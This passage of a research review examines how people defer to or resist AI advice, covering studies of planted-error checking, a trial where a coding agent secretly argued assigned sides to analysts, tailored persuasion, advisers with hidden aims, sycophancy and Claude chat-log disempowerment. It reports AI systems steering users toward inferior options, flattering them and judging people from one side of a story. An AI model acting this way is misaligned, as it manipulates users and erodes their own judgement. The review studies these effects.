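Participants in the film experiments had little besides their own memory to check the AI's answer against. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied people who had all the evidence in front of them. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to review ten figures, presented as an AI's readings of tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Each screen showed the table and the rules for reading it.

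Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. This difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people less willing to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

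The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column, and 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules. All participants saw suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the missed errors came from following the AI and how many from misreading the table.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 28 pathology specialists that Jovchevski and colleagues used to illustrate deference. Each specialist judged 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7 percent of all cases they switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 percent. Because the 7 percent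 is measured across all cases, including those where the AI was right, the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. However, some specialists might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI.

The specialists judged half of the images under time pressure. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, and the specialists relied more on the AI overall. Other research on time pressure is mixed, and in some experiments people relied on automation less when they had to hurry. Specialists with more professional experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

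### Several AIs at once

One possible safeguard is to consult more than one AI. Tsuchiya and Baba gave some participants advice from three or five equally accurate AIs instead of one. With three AIs, average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent on the income task, and it also rose on a task in which participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Five AIs did no better than three, and when the five split three to two, their advice did not improve accuracy on any task.

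Participants' responses to three AIs depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed with each other. The table shows cases in which most or all of the AIs disagreed with the participant's first answer. The first two columns of figures are RSR (right answers kept) and the last two are RAIR (wrong answers corrected).

| Task | RSR, all three AIs wrong | RSR, two of three wrong | RAIR, all three AIs right | RAIR, two of three right |
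|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Reoffending | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Dating | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

In a yes/no task, a dissenting AI necessarily sides with the participant. Having this one ally made people much better at resisting wrong advice and much worse at accepting correct advice. Unanimous human groups have a similar influence. In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, people went along with a unanimous wrong answer in 37 percent of trials. Giving more weight to a unanimous panel is reasonable if its members make mistakes independently. But Tsuchiya and Baba drew their AIs from models trained on the same 500 cases, so the AIs could share mistakes.

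### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's, even when the evidence favours the algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

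Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or younger. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The analysis covers the easier trials, in which participants could verify the advice by eye.

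The public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of these trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion, which occurred in 45.1 percent of trials for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets. By this count, the cadets rejected correct advice about eleven times as often as they accepted wrong advice.

That comparison probably exaggerates the contrast. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, which is close to the total expected if every easier trial with AI advice were counted (236 cadets with five easier trials each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, gives about 524). So the total seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

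These counts can be roughly corrected for trials in which the cadets' first answer was already right. The advice was correct in about 258 trials, roughly half the total, and the cadets switched their answer in 29 of them and failed to switch in 229. In practice rounds, 77 percent of their answers were right. At that rate, about 59 of the 258 first answers would have been wrong, so the cadets rejected correct advice in about half of the cases where they needed it. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice 20 times, or in about a tenth of the cases where that was possible. By this estimate, the cadets were still more stubborn than gullible, but by a factor of about five instead of eleven.

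The gap between the groups is harder to interpret. When the advice was wrong, 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of the cadets followed it, after adjustment for background and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training explains the gap. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others before any training. The public also got only 52 percent of the practice trials right, barely better than guessing, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment.

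People outside the military also resist good advice. In the reoffending task, participants with a single AI followed only 36 percent of the correct advice they needed. Research on advice between people has found that they typically move their own estimates only about 30 percent of the way towards an adviser's.

Some experiments find too much trust in algorithms and others too little, perhaps because they differ in whether people can see the errors. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it outperforms humans. Jones and colleagues found that students relied less on a bad adviser only when feedback exposed its mistakes. Beck and colleagues found that planting errors in the first three figures, without pointing them out, did not change how people treated the rest. People may therefore act on an AI's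 mistakes when they can't see them, and may reject a system that is better than they are after seeing it err.

### Why people follow wrong advice

The cadets followed about 8 percent of the wrong advice they got, while the puzzle solvers who opened the chat followed about 80 percent. Differences in procedure probably explain some of this gap. The cadets had already committed to an answer and could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the puzzle solvers chose to ask for help, presumably most often when they were stuck. Researchers have also proposed several psychological causes, which lead to different predictions.

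The simplest explanation is that accepting advice saves the work of checking it. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they should follow more wrong advice when disagreeing takes more work, and less when they are paid for accuracy. The typing requirement in the emissions task supports the first prediction, and the payments for film answers support the second. However, a bonus in the emissions task had no effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence and only the most accurate tenth of participants could win it. Participants in that task also spent an average of 55 seconds on the figures they judged wrongly, the same as on those they judged correctly, so the ones who missed errors were not simply rushing. More effort would not help someone find an error if they did not understand the reporting rules.

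Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. In a statistical model of the pathologists' estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate, and time pressure increased its influence. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. But an independent adviser as good as oneself deserves about equal weight, so the weight alone does not prove a bias. Anchoring should also occur when people merely see an answer. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, seeing the answer had some effect, as 17 percent of students accepted the bare message, while only about 3 percent would have switched by chance. Discussion more than doubled the 17 percent, so most of the discussion's influence came from something other than the answer itself.

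People may also believe that the AI knows better. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week before the task, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Shaw and Nave likewise found more surrender among people who trusted AI more. These are correlations, and experiments that vary the source of the advice give weaker support. In the aircraft study, neither the cadets nor the public switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but the same description made almost no difference to the public.

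In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers, without telling participants which they had. Participants ended up agreeing with the model in 83 percent of discussions and with human advisers in 65 percent. Nearly all participants with the model recognised it as an AI. About half of those with a human adviser also thought they had an AI, but those who did were no more likely to be persuaded than those who didn't. This suggests that the model was more persuasive because of what it wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59 percent of its conversations, compared with 13 percent for the human advisers.

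Marcoccia and colleagues propose a related mechanism, in which a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to reply. The jump in confidence in their experiment fits both this idea and plain trust in the AI, and they did not test the two explanations against each other.

The evidence is weakest for diffusion of responsibility, the idea that people check less because they feel the AI shares the blame. Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether responsibility for the outcome lay with the AI. Average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, even in the income task, where participants gave up about half of their right answers when a single AI disagreed. People can evidently follow wrong advice while regarding, or at least reporting, the decision as their own. In the reoffending task, one participant wrote that they could not let the AI take responsibility,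 which may help explain why people kept their own answers more often there.

More direct evidence comes from a 2000 experiment, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their accuracy. Paying people for right answers is roughly similar, but it changes the stakes as well as how responsible people feel. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to keep the stakes the same and vary only who is held responsible for a mistake.

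## Experiments on judgement calls with no correct answer

Much professional work involves questions with no correct answer to check, unlike whether an aircraft is hostile or what share of a tissue sample is tumour cells. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether an advice scheme made farms more productive must first define "productive", and could reasonably choose yield per hectare or yield per dollar spent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, call such questions underdetermined, because experts can study the same evidence and reasonably disagree if they start from different assumptions.

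When both options are defensible, nobody can call the AI's advice wrong, so over-reliance has no meaning. Researchers also can't compute RAIR, RSR or the two older ratios, because all four depend on whether the AI was right. They can still compute the switch fraction, but only for people who had a first answer, and on a judgement call many people don't have one until they have started the work.

Researchers can still measure the AI's influence if they let chance decide which option it favours. Suppose a coin flip determines whether an analyst's AI argues for option A or option B. The two groups of analysts then differ only by luck and by the AI's leaning, so a large enough difference in their choices must come from the leaning:

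influence = (share choosing A when the AI favours A) − (share choosing A when the AI favours B)

This works even if one option is far more popular. If 90 percent of analysts would choose A whatever the AI favoured, both shares are 90 percent and the influence is zero. Their choices would match the AI's leaning 90 percent of the time in one group and 10 percent in the other, which averages 50 percent. With groups of equal size, the two figures convert directly:

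share of choices that match the AI's leaning = 50% + influence ÷ 2

A match rate of 86 percent therefore means an influence of 72 percentage points. If nobody picks an option just to defy the AI, the coin flip determined 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, people would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin landed, and half of those choices matched the leaning by chance.

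### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Herdağdelen and colleagues found those figures in a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial. The analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to write and run their analyses. They had to estimate how much a voluntary advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the service.

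The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives more of the set-up in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). About 40 percent of the cooperative's members had enrolled. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but had not defined productivity. On the way to an estimate, each analyst had to make four choices:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
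|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare the farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

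A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of these decisions and in the final recommendation, and the analysts did not know this. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, reports that hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly for its assigned side, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

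Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four estimates after 17 participants had started. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the leaning had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's leaning (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
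| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

The second row covers analysts who had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, 60 percent switched, so only about 7 percent can have switched when it agreed.

The last two results were not statistically significant, but with so few people, this is only weak evidence that the leaning had no effect. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that the effect on the final recommendation could have been anywhere from zero to about 35 points. The agent may also have had less opportunity to influence the recommendation directly, because an analyst who has estimated a gain of 8 percent can hardly tell the board to end the service.

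But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leanings alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. Some of that fit may be luck, because the four leanings, each set by a coin flip, have 16 possible combinations and there were 50 analysts. Still, an AI could leave the final decision to a person and largely determine it through earlier choices that look technical.

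### Is this influence harmful?

Every option was defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the analysts' work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, gives figures for 11 people who worked without AI. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55 percent of their analyses, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. But the group without AI was small and its members had chosen to work that way, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

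The harm comes from what other people infer from the result. A board that receives a signed recommendation assumes that an expert considered the main choices, and a second analyst who reaches the same conclusion seems to confirm it. But their agreement is weak evidence if both used the same model. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned leaning, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. In ordinary use, analysts' agents aren't randomly assigned different leanings, so they could push a whole profession towards the same defensible choices.

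The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent argues for one side, because this agent was instructed to take one. It also used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects people are harder to sway when the task matters more to them or the agent's leaning conflicts with their own biases.

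### Persuaded or going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or the analysts merely went along with it. The difference matters for the analysts' autonomy in this one skill, because an analyst who weighs a good argument and accepts it has not deferred.

Some analysts seem to have gone along with the agent without being persuaded. In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and in 39 percent the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who switched after taking a side seem more likely to have been persuaded, though they may also have given in to end the disagreement quickly.

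The analysts' written justifications do not settle the matter either. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. An analyst persuaded by the agent would give its reasons, but so would one who had gone along with it and later needed a justification, because those reasons were at hand. The analysts may also have been aware of the agent's influence without mentioning it, since people asked why they measured yield per hectare normally explain the measure rather than say who suggested it. In a separate question, 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

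People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listed prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

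In the laptop experiment by Landes and colleagues, good reasons moved people no more than a bare recommendation did, which suggests that people went along with the advice rather than being persuaded by it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found the opposite in a task that people may have taken more seriously. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments. Each stock came with an argument for buying it and an argument against, and no ranking was clearly best. Participants then discussed the stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, regardless of theirs, and ranked the stocks again.

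For half of the participants, the AI framed its arguments to suit their values and circumstances, while keeping the same recommendation, evidence and order of arguments. With this tailoring, 59.2 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without it. If people had adopted whatever the AI recommended, the framing would have made no difference. Rahman and colleagues also had the AI match its style of speech to some participants' personalities, but this had no reliable effect on their rankings.

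Participants who were given tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. Participants whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved most towards it, partly because they had the most room to move. They did so even though they thought its advice less correct than others did. People can evidently follow an argument even when they notice its influence and doubt it.

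Users' ratings also give poor warning of bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for everyday financial or emotional decisions. One option was best by design, so the researchers could identify harm. Two kinds of adviser had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on financial questions. On those questions, 87 and 79 percent of participants called these advisers helpful, compared with 98 percent for a neutral one.

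### Advice that leans towards the user

Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with whatever the user already thinks, which is known as sycophancy. The worry is that this could push people further towards the choice they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including stock-market forecasts, investment choices and splitting money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with an AI instructed to be more sycophantic.

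Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who initially leaned in opposite directions and measured how far apart their final choices were, a method that needs no correct answer. The gap widens if the AI entrenches people's first leanings and narrows if it draws them away from those leanings.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between users' choices by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it compared with no AI. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that AI advice would drive choices further apart.

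Choices seem to have converged because of what the AI brought up. They converged more when a larger share of its arguments opposed the user's leaning and when it stated more facts. These are correlations, but the more sycophantic AI provides some experimental support, since it raised fewer opposing considerations and its users' choices converged less. Choices did not converge more when people chatted for longer or when the AI asked more questions, which counts against the idea that the chat helped mainly by giving people time to reflect.

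On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the movement was improvement. The rest is harder to judge. If generous and selfish people end up giving a stranger similar amounts, each group may have learned from the other side's arguments, or the AI may have weakened a real difference in values. Participants became more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, but people who got false answers about films also became more confident, so the added confidence is not good evidence that the choices improved.

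Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often. The analysts in the cooperative trial could not discount their agent's leaning this way, because it was unrelated to their own views and none of them suspected that anyone had assigned it.

### What people want from an adviser

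A person's own values can also serve as a standard when no answer is correct. In the study by Park and colleagues, one adviser matched both participants' reasons and their favoured option, while another shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option. Participants chose the second adviser 8.3 percentage points more often than the first. When they considered the advisers for new tasks, the difference shifted by 12.9 points towards the adviser that matched both, although they did not then consistently favour any adviser.

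Arguments fitted to a person's values also made the AI more persuasive in the stock-ranking experiment. An adviser can therefore use such arguments, which people look for, to promote any option.

### What follows for the interface

Checking the AI's work for errors does not help against this kind of influence, because there are no errors to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the agent's output. Such scrutiny catches invalid work, but both options in the cooperative trial were valid. According to IT之家, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in that trial, though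 50 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The agent in that trial argued honestly but still determined most of the choices, because it argued for only one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Researchers who study AI debate call a similar arrangement "consultancy". Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own, but they did not test either idea.

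Asking users for their view first is unlikely to be enough, since most analysts who had already taken a side gave it up when the agent disagreed. Showing both sides once at the start is not enough either. The people who ranked stocks had read arguments for and against each one, and a well-framed one-sided conversation still moved many of them. The other side probably has to come up again in the conversation, when the user makes the choice.

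For data analysis, Turner (2026) recommends in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the agent be instructed to point out each judgement call and explain why the analyst might decide differently. Turner also wants analysts to know how their conclusions would change under the alternatives, which an agent can often work out with little effort. The cooperative's four choices allow 16 analyses. If 15 of them put the gain above the board's threshold, the analyst need not worry much about who suggested which option. If the results split eight to eight, the board should be told that the answer depends on choices such as how the board defines productivity.

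## Evidence from workplaces, usage records and surveys

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours. Many assigned advice at random, so they can show that the advice changed people's answers, but not how working beside an AI for months affects a doctor or how often people hand over decisions in ordinary life. Evidence on those questions comes from hospitals, chat logs, questionnaires and incident reports. It is more realistic, but most of it lacks random assignment, so causes are harder to establish.

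### Unaided colonoscopies after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one, and endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen.

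After the software arrived in late 2021, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. In the three months before it arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4 percent, a fall of six points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

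The endoscopists had no advice to follow on the days without AI, so this is not over-reliance as experiments measure it. They may instead have come to depend on the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while such software was running. That finding is consistent with this explanation, but it comes from colonoscopies with the AI on.

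The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that this extra work could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel, so they could not check whether busier doctors hurried. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

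The patients may also have differed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The detection rate in colonoscopies with the AI switched on adds to the doubt. It was 25.3 percent, also lower than before the software arrived, although earlier randomised trials had found that such software raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the endoscopists had become less thorough even with the AI on, or something unrelated to skill, such as a change in patients or workload, lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They conclude that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, randomised trials exaggerate the software's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have also been exposed.

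In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on software to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This becomes unsafe if the software fails and nobody has kept up the old skill, so van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply to these and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

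Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial, which ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and examined the question in a different way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Both studies are summarised here, in percent of colonoscopies with a finding:

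| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This does not refute the Polish result. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a lapse in attention could be real but temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. For that group, a rough calculation from the raw figures is consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a gain of about three.

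It is also hard to tell whether the inexperienced endoscopists lost skill, because their first phase came about 7 months into the study on average and their last about 24 months in, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues had hoped that the gain from using the AI would last, but the rate after its removal was not significantly higher than at the start. Marks on a screen come without reasons, so they may teach less than a dialogue would.

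Polyp size may also matter. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps. In Poland, endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, after the software arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062 per colonoscopy). The losses may therefore have been mainly among less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas are rare, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

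Reviewers disagree about how worrying the evidence is. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the evidence a "reassuring signal" because unaided detection in that study did not decline. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes the research as inconsistent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats before-and-after comparisons like the Polish one as weak evidence that can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it.

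Random assignment is possible in real clinics. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and the scan-reading workload fell by 44 percent. A similar trial of skill loss would randomly assign endoscopists, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for months, then test them all unaided. Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence supports only the claim that regular use of AI might make experienced endoscopists less thorough on days without it.

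### Conversations with a chatbot

Medical records can show what doctors found but not how they reached a decision. Chat logs show more of how people decide, because people tell the chatbot what they want and sometimes what they did afterwards. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

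They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about nature. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

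This definition is close to the idea of autonomy as deciding by one's own reasons and values, but it also includes false beliefs. Under this definition, deference and loss of skill are not harmful in themselves. For example, Sharma and colleagues say that someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has not been disempowered.

A conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, asking the AI whether to send a message now is mild, regularly delegating significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe.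 For beliefs, a case is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

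These rates are low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who ask about their private lives.

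In the more serious cases, users usually asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner, and they rarely objected to the answer. Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on one side of a story, or supplied word-for-word messages for users to send. It most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought.

This may be compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a flattering AI still drew people away from their first leanings, because advice could have a moderating effect on most users and harm a few. Conlon and Schwardmann measured average effects on people doing assigned tasks, while Sharma and colleagues looked for rare and extreme cases among people who chose the topic and could keep returning to it.

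The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but people whose values have shifted have no obvious reason to complain.

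The rates for severe potential are less certain than they look. In a check against human ratings, the AI rater was within one level of the human more than 95 percent of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement. For actions, moderate cases are about 50 times as common as severe ones, so if the rater wrongly upgraded 1 in 100 moderate cases, those mistakes would make up about half of the cases it called severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

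The rates also count conversations rather than people, so one person who consults Claude about every step of a divorce could be counted dozens of times. The logs don't show what users would have done without Claude. Someone in distress who asks Claude to settle a quarrel might otherwise have asked a friend who was just as one-sided, or got no help at all.

User ratings are a poor safeguard. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where there were signs of distorted actions, as expected, since regret was one of those signs. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave high ratings. A developer who trains a chatbot to earn good ratings may therefore get no warning of this problem, and may make it worse.

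In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain it. But different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Nobody can tell from these data whether the chatbot's behaviour played a part.

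### What workers say about their own thinking

Researchers can use surveys to cover many occupations and ask about thoughts that usage logs don't record. In a study that Lee and colleagues presented at the CHI conference in 2025, 319 knowledge workers described 936 times they had used generative AI in their work. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), the workers reported less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". Bainbridge thought people perform the overseeing role badly.

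Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, note that Lee and colleagues asked workers about three kinds of confidence. Workers who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking. Those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, reported more. General trust in AI made no significant difference. Akgun and Toker conclude that whether confidence is good or bad for critical thinking depends on what the person is confident about.

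It is tempting to infer that confidence in AI makes people think less. An invented example shows how the same pattern could arise without any such effect. Suppose workers describe 50 routine tasks and 50 demanding ones. They think critically about 20 percent of the routine tasks and 80 percent of the demanding ones, regardless of how they feel about the AI. They are confident in the AI for 40 of the routine tasks but only 10 of the demanding ones. Then:

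- confident in the AI: (40 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) ÷ 50 = 32 percent with critical thinking
- not confident in the AI: (10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.8) ÷ 50 = 68 percent with critical thinking

The 36-point difference comes entirely from the kind of task. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between tasks, but not for unrecorded ones. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since people who rarely check an AI's work find few of its mistakes and may become more confident in it as a result.

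Self-reports also depend on workers remembering how hard they thought, and those who see themselves as careful may rate both their ability to evaluate AI output and their critical thinking highly. People also don't reliably report what influenced them. In the farming cooperative trial, only 15 percent of the analysts mentioned the agent when they justified choices that it had largely determined.

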